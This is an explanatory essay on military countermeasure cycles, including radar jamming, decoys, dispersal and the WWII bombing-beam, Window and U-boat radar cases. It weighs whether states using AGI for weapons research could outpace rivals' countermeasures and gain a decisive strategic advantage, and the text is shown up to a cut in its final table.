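# Countermeasure cycles in war and whether AGI-driven weapons research could outrun them

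## The disagreement and the ideas behind it

A military countermeasure is any device, deployment or tactic that reduces the effect of an enemy weapon or sensor. Examples include jamming a drone's radio link and parking aircraft far apart so that one bomb cannot destroy them all. Armed forces have answered new weapons with countermeasures for centuries. Informed people disagree about whether they could keep doing so against a state that used very advanced artificial intelligence to design its weapons.

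Alex Weisiger, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, uses the war in Ukraine as a guide in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* (2025). Weisiger observes that both armies put more into jammers and plain netting as drones grew more important there, and concludes that "every innovation spurs counter-innovations to limit its effects". In *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* (2026), Govind Pimpale imagines a state that tries to disarm a nuclear rival. Pimpale grants that the rival will work on countermeasures, but argues that the attacker will be working on answers to them and, with better AI for research, "will be able to iterate much faster".

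The two statements are compatible. Weisiger's doesn't specify timing, so an innovation could spur a counter-innovation next month or in ten years. Pimpale's is about rates and assumes that countermeasures will come. Weisiger also expects AGI to bring real military gains, though smaller ones than many people assume, and Pimpale concedes that a state usually finds it much easier to keep its ability to retaliate than to defend itself against attack. Their remaining disagreement is mostly about timing.

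### One turn of the cycle

Suppose an army flies drones whose cameras identify enemy trucks by their outline. The enemy builds plywood decoys, and the drones waste missiles on them. The army then adds a heat sensor, which exposes the decoys because they have no warm engines. Some weeks later, the enemy puts a small stove in every decoy. The heat sensor is a counter-countermeasure, a change that restores the effect of a weapon or sensor after a countermeasure. The repeated sequence is called an action-reaction cycle.

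In the speech *Mutual Deterrence* (1967), US secretary of defense Robert McNamara blamed the Cold War nuclear arms race on an "action-reaction phenomenon", in which a build-up by either superpower, or even the realistic prospect of one, forced the other to respond. Arms Control Wonk (2014), a blog on nuclear policy, reproduces the passage. The National Institute for Public Policy (2021), a US think tank, disputes that this theory of why arsenals grow describes what Washington and Moscow did.

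The countermeasure cycle in the example of the trucks and stoves does not depend on McNamara's theory, since an army can counter a sensor whether or not arms budgets rise together. But one part of his speech still applies, because a state that reacts to a weapon it only expects may have a countermeasure half finished when the weapon appears.

### AGI, superintelligence and takeoff

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is an AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as human experts, though some papers define it differently. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, require AGI to match the most competent humans on most cognitive tasks. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) uses the median human as the standard, and *A Definition of AGI* (2025) uses a well-educated adult. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario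 Analysis* (2026) treats AGI as a family of related concepts with different strategic implications, which is a sensible approach when comparing predictions.

The choice of standard matters a good deal for weapons research. The median human cannot design a missile seeker, so a laboratory full of specialists would gain less from an AI at that level than from one that matched the specialists. The laboratory would still gain something, though. Current models already exceed people at many tasks, so the first AGI will be superhuman in places, as *From AGI to ASI* points out. Most arguments about AI-designed weapons depend on the expert standard, even when it is unstated.

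Superintelligence is an AI far better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. People who expect it to arrive think its military importance would go beyond any single invention. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes it as "a way to fast-track all future military innovation". The political scientist James Fearon questions the concept itself. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, he calls the usual wording a placeholder more than a definition, because nobody can describe an ability that, by assumption, nobody can yet conceive of. He suggests asking what such a system could not do.

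The question of takeoff is how suddenly all this might arrive. The proposed mechanism is a loop in which AI systems help with AI research, which produces better AI systems, which help more. A fast takeoff is a rise from roughly human-level to far superhuman AI within weeks or months, but definitions vary. Pimpale's *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* reserves "fast" for hours to weeks and calls a rise over months to years slow, so a four-month takeoff would be slow by that definition. It is therefore safer to ask how many months a writer means.

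Takeoff speed matters here because it affects the gap between rivals. According to Pimpale, a fast takeoff would leave the first developer far ahead of everyone, with access to technologies otherwise decades off, while in a slow takeoff several projects would advance together and none would gain a massive lead. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that although very advanced AI might well overwhelm a rival that had only today's AI, it would not necessarily overwhelm one whose AI was one step behind. The relevant contest is between a leading side, the state with the more capable AI for weapons research, and a lagging side that has improved too.

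### Decisive strategic advantage

The most that one side could win in this contest is a decisive strategic advantage. The term comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), where it means a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for "complete world domination". Whether an advantage is decisive depends on what rivals have, as the EA Forum's entry *Decisive strategic advantage* explains. A technology that would have let its owner conquer the world in the year 1000 might not be enough now. Domination can also be harder to achieve than destruction, because the winner may have to be safe from whatever the losers can still do.

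Later writers have adjusted the definition. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) requires that the holder can keep its position indefinitely. Pimpale requires the ability to stop every rival from developing stronger technology and a plausible political will to use that ability. Sam Winter-Levy, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, thinks the concept is underspecified and conflates several different things.

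The early American monopoly on the atomic bomb shows how hard it is to judge whether a weapon gives a decisive strategic advantage. Members of an online reading group on Bostrom's book argued over this case in 2014, in Katja Grace's session *Superintelligence 7*. One member thought the United States could have dominated the world by bombing Soviet cities and quickly building more bombs. Another replied that the Soviet Union had recovered after losing a great deal of territory, much of its army and most of its factories in 1941 and 1942. No experiment can settle the question. The United States did hold a weapon its rival lacked, and the period ended without a preventive war.

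A lasting military advantage could also fall well short of world domination. Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish a "strategic monopoly", which would upset the nuclear balance, from a lesser dominance that would let a state subdue adversaries while leaving nuclear deterrence intact. Skeptics who show that AGI would not let its first owner dominate the world therefore still need a separate argument that it would give no lasting military advantage.

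### Two speeds

Winter-Levy stated the disagreement between the two camps most clearly in an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won't end nuclear deterrence*, which the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, published in March 2026. For Winter-Levy, the critical question is whether AI progresses and turns into advantage faster, in calendar months or years, than the states whose nuclear arsenals it threatens can adapt. If it does, windows of vulnerability open, during which one side has a weapon that the other cannot yet counter. A fast takeoff could open them, and so could an ordinary pace of progress if bureaucracy or politics slowed the threatened state's response. The same comparison works for conventional weapons.

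Much of the disagreement depends on what it takes to turn a design into an advantage. A design threatens nobody until the leading side fields the weapon, which means producing it in quantity, delivering it to units and training them to use it. The lagging side has to do the same with its countermeasure. Two measures of time describe the contest. The interval is the time between one new weapon from the leading side and the next. The response time is the time from a weapon's first use or fielding until an effective countermeasure is in service at useful scale.

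As a hypothetical example, suppose a new weapon appears every 12 months and the lagging side needs 4 months to counter each one. That side is exposed for a third of the time. If AI cuts the interval between weapons to 3 months but the response still takes 4, each new weapon arrives a month before the counter to the last one is ready, and the lagging side is always exposed. If AI also cuts the response time to 1 month, the lagging side is again exposed for a third of the time, but in shorter spells. A faster cycle therefore does not by itself favour either side. Not every new weapon creates a new period of exposure, since an old countermeasure may work against it too. For example, a net that stops one model of drone may stop the next.

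The same arithmetic shows why faster research might not be enough. Suppose the heat sensor in the truck example takes twenty times as much engineering work as the stove that defeats it. If both sides put equal effort into their projects, the leading side must do research twenty times as fast to finish at the same time. With a tenfold lead, it would iterate much faster, as Pimpale expects, and still fall behind. If the sensor takes only twice as much work as the stove, a tenfold lead is more than enough. The outcome depends on how the lead compares with the difference in difficulty, and on how much of each side's time goes into research rather than building and training.

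### Existing, cheap and timely countermeasures

People debating this subject often conflate the claims that a countermeasure exists, that it is cheap, and that it arrives in time, but evidence for one of these claims is not evidence for the others.

Fearon mainly argues that countermeasures would exist. If a state used AGI to try to escape its vulnerability to nuclear attack, Fearon writes in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, other states would make concerted efforts to stop it, and they would have many options even without AGI of their own. A believer in superintelligence can always reply by imagining a capability that defeats each option. Fearon compares this to Calvinball, the comic-strip game whose players invent the rules as they go, and objects that no useful discussion of policy is possible if every capability consistent with physics is allowed. In a debate, it is fair to expect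 proponents to name a weapon and explain why nothing would work against it, but someone could still invent a weapon that nobody had named.

Some countermeasures are cheap. Winter-Levy and the other guest on the 80,000 Hours podcast, the lawyer and former White House official Nikita Lalwani, list simple ways to frustrate an AI-assisted search for missile launchers on trucks. A state could hang netting over roads, build dummy vehicles, or make the trucks drive faster. But many countermeasures are very expensive, including missile defence. Winter-Levy mentions talk in the United States of spending about $3.5 trillion over 20 years on a system that might stop North Korea's long-range missiles but not Russia's. Anyone whose argument depends on countermeasures being cheap therefore has to show this for each weapon.

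Timeliness is the hardest of the three to establish in advance. Winter-Levy's example of a late countermeasure is the Soviet submarine fleet. Quieter submarines were plainly possible, because the Americans had them, but from the 1960s to the 1980s the Soviet navy may have been slow to change its technology and habits, and for a while the US Navy was good at tracking its submarines. Cheap measures tend to be quick because there is less to build, which may be why people confuse cheapness with speed. But some cheap measures, such as rewriting a doctrine, can take years.

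How long an advantage lasts also depends on when the lagging side learns of it. Rivals can see a state filling an ocean with sensors or building a vast missile shield, and they can start work on a countermeasure long before the project is finished. Winter-Levy contrasts this with software that gets much better at reading intelligence a state already collects, a breakthrough that rivals might not notice at all. They could then leave a good countermeasure unused and would remain exposed until they found out.

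### Racing, preventive attack and deterrence

Governments are already acting on guesses about whether countermeasures could keep pace with AGI-driven weapons research. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. A race to AGI makes most sense if the winner's lead will last. Rendall and colleagues fear that the mere possibility of world domination could set off an intense arms race, with less care for safety. If countermeasures keep pace, winning is worth less, and Weisiger argues that policymakers who understood this would have much less reason for haste or secrecy.

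A lagging state that expects to be defenceless next year may prefer to attack this year, and Hendrycks and colleagues expect rivals to sabotage any project that seems to be heading for a monopoly on power. Conversely, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues at OpenAI argue in *AI and International Security* (2026) that a nation is less likely to strike first if it believes it has time to develop a response. Either belief could have these effects even if it were wrong. Patell and Guest think it far from clear that a decisive strategic advantage is possible, but they still worry that fear of one could start a war. They add that a state might need less reassurance if it expected its rival's lead to be temporary.

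Between nuclear powers, the question matters for deterrence, which depends on each side's second-strike force, the nuclear weapons it could still use after a nuclear attack. As long as those forces survive, even a much richer and better-armed state has to limit its demands. Winter-Levy thinks they probably will survive, because states have every incentive to protect them, but warns that protecting them creates other dangers. For example, missile trucks that drive faster have more accidents. A government that fears losing its communications may give lower-ranking officers the authority to launch, which preserves its deterrent but raises the risk that someone uses it by mistake.

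## How countermeasures work and why they are often cheap

A guided weapon has to find its target, recognise it, reach it and do enough damage. Its designers must get every step right, while the designers of a countermeasure can attack whichever step looks weakest. This is the main reason a cheap device can sometimes defeat an expensive one. Jamming and decoys interfere with finding and recognising the target. Dispersal and hardening limit the damage. Changes in doctrine, the rules and habits by which a force fights, can disrupt any step.

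### Jamming

A radar transmits a pulse of radio energy and picks up the small part that bounces back from an aircraft. The pulse spreads out on its way to the aircraft, so its strength falls with the square of the distance. The echo spreads out in the same way on its return, so the energy that reaches the radar falls with the fourth power of the distance, and an aircraft twice as far away returns one sixteenth as much. A jammer is a radio transmitter, often on the aircraft itself, that fills the radar's channel with noise. Its signal travels only one way, so doubling the distance still leaves a quarter of it.

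A weak jammer can hide a large aircraft because the radar's echo fades faster with distance than the jamming does. Suppose the echo's strength at distance R is A/R⁴, where A depends mainly on the radar's power and the size of the aircraft, and the jammer's is B/R², where B depends mainly on the jammer's power. The jamming is then (B/A)R² times as strong as the echo, and the two are equal where R = √(A/B). Closer than that, the echo shows through the noise. Engineers call this distance the burn-through range (USAF Test Pilot School, *Electronic Combat Systems*, 1989). If the burn-through range is 10 kilometres, the jamming is 4 times as strong as the echo at 20 kilometres and 100 times as strong at 100 kilometres. To detect the aircraft at 20 kilometres, the radar would need four times the power.

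American bombers over Germany in the Second World War carried jammers that radiated only six watts, according to Electronics World's *Electronic Countermeasures* (1959). The crews also dropped metal foil to create false radar echoes. German gunners needed fewer than 800 shells to bring down a bomber without these countermeasures and about 3,000 for one with them.

Radar operators can respond by switching to another frequency, where a jammer tuned to the old one doesn't affect them. The jammer can then cover a wide band of frequencies at once, but this puts less power into each frequency. The wartime jammers put their six watts into a band 7 megahertz wide. If they had spread that power over 70 megahertz, only a tenth as much noise would have reached any one radar's channel, and the burn-through range would have roughly tripled. A jammer can instead sweep a narrow signal across the band, but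 this leaves each radar short gaps without noise, in which an experienced operator can work.

Noise also hides an aircraft's distance better than its direction, so designers gave some missiles a mode for steering towards the jammer. A redesigned version of the US Navy's Talos missile performed better in tests against targets that jammed it than against those that did not, according to Hyatt's *Fleet Air Defense*, an article in the journal of the laboratory that developed Talos.

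### Decoys

A weapon that can detect objects still has to tell targets from everything else, and radar is often poor at this. The wartime foil strips were cut to a length that resonated with German radar waves. According to *Electronics Warfare* (1945), an official US account by the Joint Board on Scientific Information Policy, a bundle weighing less than 2 ounces (57 grams) returned as strong an echo as a bomber.

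Some of Ukraine's decoys are nearly as simple. *True to life but without the price tag* (Bell, Tarasova and Bairin) describes how the steel company Metinvest uses old sewer pipes to build decoy M777 howitzers for under $1,000 each. The real American gun costs several million dollars. Plywood alone does not give off the right heat, so the company adds metal to its models. If a design survives too long at the front, the designers rework it. Volunteers who built imitation anti-tank launchers cut the cost from about $100 to $30 each as production grew, according to Euromaidan Press' *Masters of illusion* (2024). Russia fired at least 10 Kalibr cruise missiles at fake HIMARS rocket launchers in the first week of their use, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Destroy me quickly* (2024), citing The Washington Post. Estimates of a Kalibr's price run from $1 million to $6.5 million.

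How much decoys help depends on how well the attacker can tell them from real targets. Suppose 10 real launchers stand among 90 decoys. The attacker recognises every real launcher but also mistakes some decoys for real ones. It fires one $1 million missile at each object it believes is real, and every missile destroys its target.

| Share of decoys mistaken for real launchers | Missiles fired | Cost per real launcher destroyed |
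|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100 | $10 million |
| 50% | 55 | $5.5 million |
| 20% | 28 | $2.8 million |
| 5% | 14.5 on average | $1.45 million |
| 0% | 10 | $1 million |

A sensor that exposes four out of five decoys therefore cuts the attacker's cost by almost three quarters. The defender can raise that cost back to $10 million by using 450 decoys instead of 90. At $1,000 each, the extra 360 would cost $360,000, provided the defender had places to put them and people to look after them. Each would cost more if it also needed a stove, as in the earlier truck example.

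The attacker's sensor can also misclassify real launchers as decoys. If it misclassifies two launchers this way and still mistakes 20% of the decoys for launchers, the attacker fires 26 missiles, pays $3.25 million for each launcher destroyed, and leaves two intact.

A decoy may need to work for only a few minutes. Modern War Institute's *False Targets, Real Survivability*, by two US air defence officers, explains that Ukraine's imitation Patriot batteries only have to look real in the low-resolution video of a cheap reconnaissance drone. By the time Russian analysts spot a wooden missile in the footage, the real battery has fired or moved. Crews stay near the decoys and reposition the equipment, because a Patriot site with nobody around would look suspicious. By May 2025 Russian officials had claimed to have destroyed at least five Patriot systems, and they claimed up to five more later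 that year. Ukraine had received only seven batteries by October and was still using Patriots.

Ryan and Singer (2025), in *The Future of Deception in War*, repeat an old intelligence maxim that deception becomes harder as the victim gains more channels of information. A painted wooden launcher may fool an attacker's camera, but if the attacker adds a heat sensor and a radio receiver, the decoy also needs the right temperature and radio transmissions.

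### Dispersal and hardening

Many weapons are efficient only against targets that are close together. The Joint Board on Scientific Information Policy calculated that German anti-aircraft guns could land over 80 percent of their shells inside a space the size of a standard American bomber formation. A bomber in that formation faced several times the risk of one in the looser British stream. But flying close together let American gunners protect one another from fighters and concentrated their bombs. Spreading out would have reduced the danger from anti-aircraft fire but increased the danger from fighters.

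Aircraft on the ground present a similar problem. *The United States Can't Afford to Not Harden its Air Bases* (Shugart and Walton, 2025) cites a 1999 estimate that a single accurate Chinese ballistic missile carrying many small bombs could damage scores of fighters on an open ramp. If the air force spreads those fighters over ten bases, the attacker needs at least ten missiles to hit them all and must know which bases are currently in use. The attacker can respond by building more missiles or watching the bases more closely.

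The US Air Force asked for $538 million for its dispersed-basing concept in fiscal 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. Dispersed aircraft also fly less, even if no missile arrives. In *Assessing Agile Combat Employment for the Pacific Air Forces*, Mills, Costello and colleagues (2024) attribute this to small detachments having fewer spare aircraft and to repairs taking longer where there is less maintenance capacity. A single base with three spares can cover any three breakdowns, but if the same aircraft are divided among four bases, at least one base has no spare.

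Hardening leaves the target in place and raises the force needed to damage it. A concrete aircraft shelter stops fragments and near misses, so the attacker needs a direct hit with a warhead that can penetrate the roof. Walton and Shugart's *Concrete Sky* puts the price of a shelter at about $30 million and that of a new B-21 bomber at over $600 million. At those prices, the shelter pays for itself financially if it lowers the bomber's chance of destruction by 5 percentage points. China has over 3,000 aircraft shelters at its military airfields, including more than 800 hardened ones.

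American commanders have disagreed about whether hardening bases is good value. The head of Pacific Air Forces said in 2023 that it did not look cost-effective. Shugart and Walton favour shelters but grant that other passive measures generally cost less and bring a higher return. Shelters are also hard to combine with dispersal, because an air force that uses more bases has more places to harden. Since a shelter cannot move, an attacker who knows where it is may bomb the runway or block the exit instead of breaking the concrete. In June 2025 Israeli strikes left Iran's missile tunnels largely intact but sealed the entrances, trapping launchers inside.

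### Changed doctrine

Every weapon depends on assumptions about how the enemy will behave, and the enemy may be able to change that behaviour without new equipment. In the Pacific war, American aircrews learned to find Japanese radars by following their signals. Electronics World describes how Japanese operators responded by switching off their radars when aircraft came near. This protected the radars, but they detected nothing when they would have been most useful.

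A new tactic can also make a modest device far more effective. When American aircraft were suffering heavy losses to air defence missiles early in the Vietnam War, Hyatt's laboratory combined jamming with a prescribed manoeuvre. The jamming slowed the missile system's response, and the manoeuvre then threw off the missile. Hyatt reports that the combination reduced the system's effectiveness to near zero. To restore the threat, the other side would have had to build a missile with quicker guidance, whereas the pilots mainly had to learn a manoeuvre.

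Retreating out of range is a change of habit with a larger drawback. Bruegel, a Brussels think tank, noted that during the 2026 war with Iran the United States pulled back from some of its bases in the region and flew from further away. Shugart and Walton estimate that airfields near the fighting can keep three to five times as much air power on station as distant ones, so aircraft that retreat may survive the enemy's missiles but lose most of their usefulness.

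An organisation's rules can also keep it from using a countermeasure that it could easily afford, such as decoys made of wood and paint. A US Patriot battery has no decoys in its standard equipment, and its commander would in effect need approval from a division or corps commander to use them, according to the Modern War Institute article. Ukrainian brigades, and even single batteries, run their own decoys.

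### The cost-exchange ratio

The usual measure of cheapness is the cost-exchange ratio, the amount the side with the countermeasure must spend to cancel one dollar of its opponent's spending. A ratio below one favours that side.

Tugendhat's *The Economics of Victory in Ukraine and Defeat in Iran* puts the cost of the attack drones Iran used in 2026 at $20,000 to $50,000 each. If the $1,000 imitation howitzer draws a drone in that range, the defender has spent 2 to 5 cents for each dollar the attacker loses. If only one decoy in ten draws a drone, the figure rises to 20 to 50 cents, which still favours the defender.

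A Patriot PAC-3 MSE interceptor missile, which is also a countermeasure, costs $3.9 million, according to Small Wars Journal (2026). Against the same drones, the defender spends between $78 and $195 for every dollar the attacker spends. US military protocol calls for at least two missiles per target (Oman Observer, *How Iran's low-tech drones have cost the US*), and firing two doubles the range to between $156 and $390. Gulf states still fired hundreds of these interceptors at Iranian drones.

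They may have been right to do so, because an interceptor that saves a $600 million bomber is a bargain, however little the drone cost. The ratio leaves out the value of what the defender is protecting and how rich each side is. It matters most in a long contest, when the defender may run out of interceptors before the attacker runs out of drones. Costlow (2022) adds in *A Curious Criterion* that judging missile defences by this ratio assumes that the adversary knows the true ratio.

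Allied jamming of German gun-directing radars gives a rough idea of how cheap a whole countermeasures programme can be. The Joint Board on Scientific Information Policy valued the radars and their crews at about $1 billion, and estimated that countermeasures cut the effectiveness of the gunfire they directed to a quarter of normal. The guns shot down 150 bombers of the England-based force in bad-weather raids, so at full effectiveness they might have shot down 600. The 450 bombers saved were worth about $150 million, twice the cost of the countermeasures programme against those guns. If the programme therefore cost about $75 million and cancelled three quarters of a billion-dollar investment, the Allies spent about 10 cents for each dollar of German investment they cancelled.

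That figure comes from a victorious government's assessment of its own work. Germany had also made jamming more effective by almost stopping development of new radars for two years after the fall of France, because it was confident of a short war. The same jammers would probably have achieved less against a rival that kept changing its equipment.

Countermeasures that are cheap per copy can still be expensive to develop. According to CSIS's *Countermeasures, Penetration Aids, and Missile Defense*, the American effort to get nuclear missiles past enemy defences, which included manoeuvring warheads as well as decoys, had cost more than $1.9 billion by 1978, or $9.4 billion in 2024 dollars. Some early dispensers of chaff, a radar-reflecting material, did not fully hide the warhead, and chaff and decoys could triple the weight of a missile's payload. Air Force engineers came to prefer adding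 more real warheads, which cost about as much as decoys and were more likely to get through. In a 1961 Soviet test, operators of an experimental defence system could tell the first inflatable decoys from the warhead, according to the system's chief designer.

The sewer-pipe howitzer costs a small fraction of the price of a real gun. These decoys are limited by the weight a missile can carry, and a convincing fake warhead may weigh nearly as much as a real one.

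### Nuclear weapons and deterrence

Nobody has found a cheap way to defend cities against nuclear explosives. National Academies Press' *Post-Cold War Conflict Deterrence* (1997) explains why with the example of a half-megaton weapon that could kill half a million people. If each life is valued at $1 million, a weapon and delivery system costing $10 million to $100 million could destroy about $500 billion in value. A defence that stopped 90 percent of incoming weapons would be very good against drones, but if 100 such warheads were launched, the ten that got through could still kill five million people.

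Nuclear states have therefore relied mainly on deterrence, the threat to strike back. Deterrence gives an enemy a reason not to launch a bomb, though it does not reduce the effect of one that explodes. It works as long as the threatened state's second-strike force can survive an attack, and cheap countermeasures such as netting and dummy vehicles can help that force survive. Weisiger draws on this to argue that AGI would not protect its owner from a rival's nuclear arsenal as long as nuclear weapons remain easier to hide than to find and easier to launch than to stop.

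The nuclear case limits what skeptics can infer from jammers and decoys. If AGI produced another weapon as destructive as a nuclear bomb and as hard to stop, the lagging side might have no useful countermeasure. It would need a way to retaliate, and camouflage netting and plywood decoys could not substitute for that.

### Specific and general countermeasures

Some countermeasures lose their value when the device they work against changes. Foil strips reflect radar best when their length is about half the radar's wavelength, so a radar on a very different wavelength needs different strips. Other countermeasures, such as dispersal, work more broadly. Dispersal protects against almost any weapon whose area of damage is smaller than the gaps between targets, whether it arrives by missile, aircraft or artillery shell.

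This difference matters when comparing the leading side's interval with the lagging side's response time. If every new weapon needs its own countermeasure, a leading side that invents weapons five times as fast forces its rival to develop five times as many countermeasures. But if the rival has already dispersed its aircraft and put them under concrete, several of those weapons may achieve little when they first appear. The rival loses flying time and spends heavily on construction even if the weapons never appear.

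Weapons designers can counter each kind of jamming separately or remove the weakness that jamming exploits. Early American anti-aircraft missiles moved a receiving beam around the target and worked out the target's direction from changes in signal strength over time. A jammer that varied its own strength at about the same rate could spoil the measurement. Engineers devised a separate fix for each kind of jamming, but Hyatt calls this effort futile because many of the fixes created new weaknesses. A design called monopulse solved the problem by comparing signals from several beams at the same instant, so that changes over time no longer mattered. Hyatt, writing in 1992, knew of no way to defeat monopulse by varying a jammer's signal.

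Laboratories had worked out versions of monopulse in the 1940s, but engineers didn't build it into Talos until the 1960s. One early version needed 98 vacuum tubes and was too bulky for a missile. The Navy could adopt the design only once solid-state electronics had made it small enough. A general solution can therefore be known for years before anyone can build it.

A force can also get broad protection by combining specific countermeasures that fail in different ways. German engineers tried to escape the jamming by shifting their radars' frequency, and to defeat the foil with circuits that separated moving objects from stationary ones. The two fixes were hard to use together, so each left the radar more exposed to the other countermeasure. The Joint Board on Scientific Information Policy counted 13 German attachments in service and 19 more in development at the end of the war. It estimated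 that roughly 4,000 Germans worked on the problem, about ten times the number of trained US engineers working on radar countermeasures. Germany put far more engineering effort into restoring its radars than the other side put into disrupting them, and still fell behind.

Keating's *Hedge with Non-Kinetic Defense* applies the same logic to ships today. It assumes a missile with a 90 percent chance of finding and killing an unprotected ship, and measures such as decoys, radar-absorbing tiles and jammers that each cut the missile's effectiveness by about 80 percent. Keating concludes that the attacker might need four times as many missiles. If the measures worked independently, these assumptions would imply a much larger effect. For a 90 percent chance of at least one kill, the attacker would need 1 missile against an unprotected ship, 12 against a ship with one measure and 63 against a ship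 with two. Real measures overlap, since a seeker good enough to defeat one disguise may defeat another, so the fourfold estimate is probably safer.

General countermeasures have gaps too, and an intelligent opponent will look for them. Dispersal helps against a $10 million missile because it forces the attacker to use a missile on each small group of aircraft. It helps much less against a $20,000 drone, because an attacker with enough drones can afford to send several after every aircraft it can find.

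## Whether countermeasures have come in time

A cheap countermeasure helps only if it arrives in time, and skeptics of a lasting AGI advantage usually argue from history that it will. Weisiger's essay is the main recent statement of their case. With the assumption about timing written out, the argument has four premises:

1. Every weapon depends on something that an enemy can deny, such as surprise, a radio link or a target that stays in one place.
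2. A successful weapon draws the enemy's attention.
3. An enemy who works on the problem can find a countermeasure.
4. The countermeasure arrives before the weapon decides the war.

If all four hold for every new weapon, no weapon gives its owner a lasting advantage.

Weisiger has a good argument that even a perfect strategist could not rely on easy victories, because capable opponents learn to be unpredictable. If a convoy commander tosses a coin to choose between two routes and the attacker can watch only one, the attacker will miss the convoy half the time, however clever its planners are. But the coin toss does not help if the attacker has enough forces to watch both routes or builds a sensor that covers the whole ocean.

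Weisiger also expects any technology that gives one side a large advantage to become an obvious target for the other. Well-matched armies fire on each other so heavily that no such system would survive for long. An army that depended on AGI-controlled machines would have to keep replacing them, so its production capacity would limit its advantage.

The record of jamming, decoys and dispersal makes it plausible that an enemy can find some countermeasure to most weapons, with nuclear explosives as the great exception. The premise that countermeasures come in time is much harder to defend. Weisiger gives no dates for it, and one of his own examples fits it poorly. He points out that Germany's conquest of France in 1940 was a gamble, because the French and British could have cut off the attacking columns if they had understood the plan sooner. But they did not, and France fell in six weeks. Armies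 learned to deal with that kind of attack only later.

### The bombing beams

In 1940 German bombers found British cities at night by following radio beams. The physicist R. V. Jones, who led British intelligence work against the beams, described this in a 1947 lecture, available as the CIA's *Scientific Intelligence*. The Germans used three systems in turn, and the British took a different amount of time to respond to each.

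The German Knickebein system guided bombers with radio beams that crossed over the target. Over London, the crossing was little more than half a mile wide. Jones worked out what the Germans were doing in June 1940. An authority on radio waves insisted that such a beam could not bend far enough around the earth to reach a bomber over England, and the search continued only because Churchill personally ordered it. A search aircraft found the beams on the night of 21 June. By the time the night bombing campaign began in late August, the British had enough jammers to disrupt the system, and many bombs meant for London fell in open country.

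The X-Gerät was more accurate, and only one German unit carried it. In November that unit began dropping incendiaries to mark targets for the rest of the bomber force, starting with Coventry. The British already knew which radio frequencies to jam, but they had measured the signal's modulation wrongly. Their jamming had no effect until they examined the equipment from a bomber that crashed in late November. Jones dates the effective countermeasure to January 1941, about two months after Coventry.

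The British had worked out the third system, the Y-Gerät, several months in advance, helped by some lucky guesses and an anonymous letter about German research that had reached them in 1939. When the Germans first relied on it to mark targets, they found that the British were already jamming it.

Jamming made the bombing less accurate, but the RAF took longer to find an effective way to shoot down the bombers. The US Office of the Secretary of Defense's *Technological Innovation During Protracted War* (2015) recounts how Henry Tizard, who chaired Britain's air defence committee, predicted soon after trials began in 1936 that if radar gave good warning by day, an enemy would switch to bombing at night, and British fighters would then need radar of their own. When the Luftwaffe turned to night raids on London in September 1940, the airborne sets weren't ready. During one raid on Birmingham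 in November, Britain had 100 aircraft in the air and the Germans lost a single plane, by accident. In January 1941 the RAF needed 198 sorties for each German aircraft it shot down. Better radar on the ground and in the fighters was in service by April and cut this to 47.

The British took about seven months to counter night bombing, even though Tizard had expected it for roughly four years. The warning gave them a chance to have their countermeasure ready, but they still had to finish building it.

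### Window

Window was the British name for foil strips that created false radar echoes. According to *The Radar Eye Blinded* (Kuehl, 1992), Britain and Germany had both recognised the idea's potential by the late 1930s. Each feared that the other would copy it, and German leaders even forbade further research.

Britain had a working version of Window, its radar-jamming foil, by late 1941 and planned to use it in May 1942, then postponed. One sound reason for waiting was that British radars were as vulnerable to foil as German ones. By late 1942 Britain had new radars that worked despite the foil, and in December Jones learned from an intercepted message that the Germans already knew the principle. The argument still continued, with Bomber Command blaming its losses mainly on guns and the chiefs of staff worrying that the Luftwaffe would use foil against the coming landings in Sicily. Churchill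 approved Window on 15 July 1943, and nine days later the RAF dropped it over Hamburg, where German searchlights swung about wildly and gunners fired blind.

The Würzburg radar had been guiding German night fighters since early 1941, so the British response time was about two and a half years. For roughly 20 months of that period, Britain had a countermeasure and chose not to use it, so engineering speed alone does not explain most of the delay.

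The Germans took about five months to respond to Window. The Office of the Secretary of Defense study reports that by the end of 1943 they had fitted some 1,500 Würzburg radars with devices that helped a skilled operator tell an aircraft from foil. Their night fighters also began to home in on the radar that British bombers carried for navigation, and had their most successful period of the war that winter. In *White Lecture Brisbane, 1943*, White told Allied staff in Australia that Window had reduced bomber losses "for many months", which can have meant five months at most because he was speaking late in 1943.

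German radar had largely caught up with Allied radar by late 1944, but the Luftwaffe did not have enough aircraft by then to carry the new sets. Although the Germans had answered Window in time for the air battles of that winter, they caught up in radar too late to affect the war.

### Radar against U-boats

The best data on any wartime countermeasure cycle come from the Bay of Biscay, which German submarines had to cross between their French bases and the Atlantic. They had to surface on the way to recharge their batteries, and Allied aircraft searched for them. In June 1942 the British began night attacks using a radar with a wavelength of about 1.5 metres, and a searchlight for the last mile, where the radar could not detect the submarine. The Germans had captured one of these radars in Tunisia that spring. They adapted a French receiver, the Metox, to warn crews of radar signals so that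 they could dive. The first boats had it by September and the whole force by about December, three to six months after the night attacks began.

In February 1943 the Allies started fitting radar with a wavelength of 10 centimetres, which the Metox could not receive. The table uses monthly data from McCue's *U-Boats in the Bay of Biscay* (1990), and the number of crossings comes from the German submarine command's war diary.

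| Month | Situation | Allied flying hours | Sightings per 100 crossings | Submarines sunk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 1942 | Night attacks, few Metox sets | 3,200 | 57 | 0 |
| December 1942 | Metox on most boats | 3,400 | 13 | 0 |
| May 1943 | 10-centimetre radar in service | 5,350 | 88 | 7 |
| July 1943 | Same radar, more flying | 8,700 | 105 | 13 |
| August 1943 | Boats stay submerged | 7,000 | 16 | 5 |

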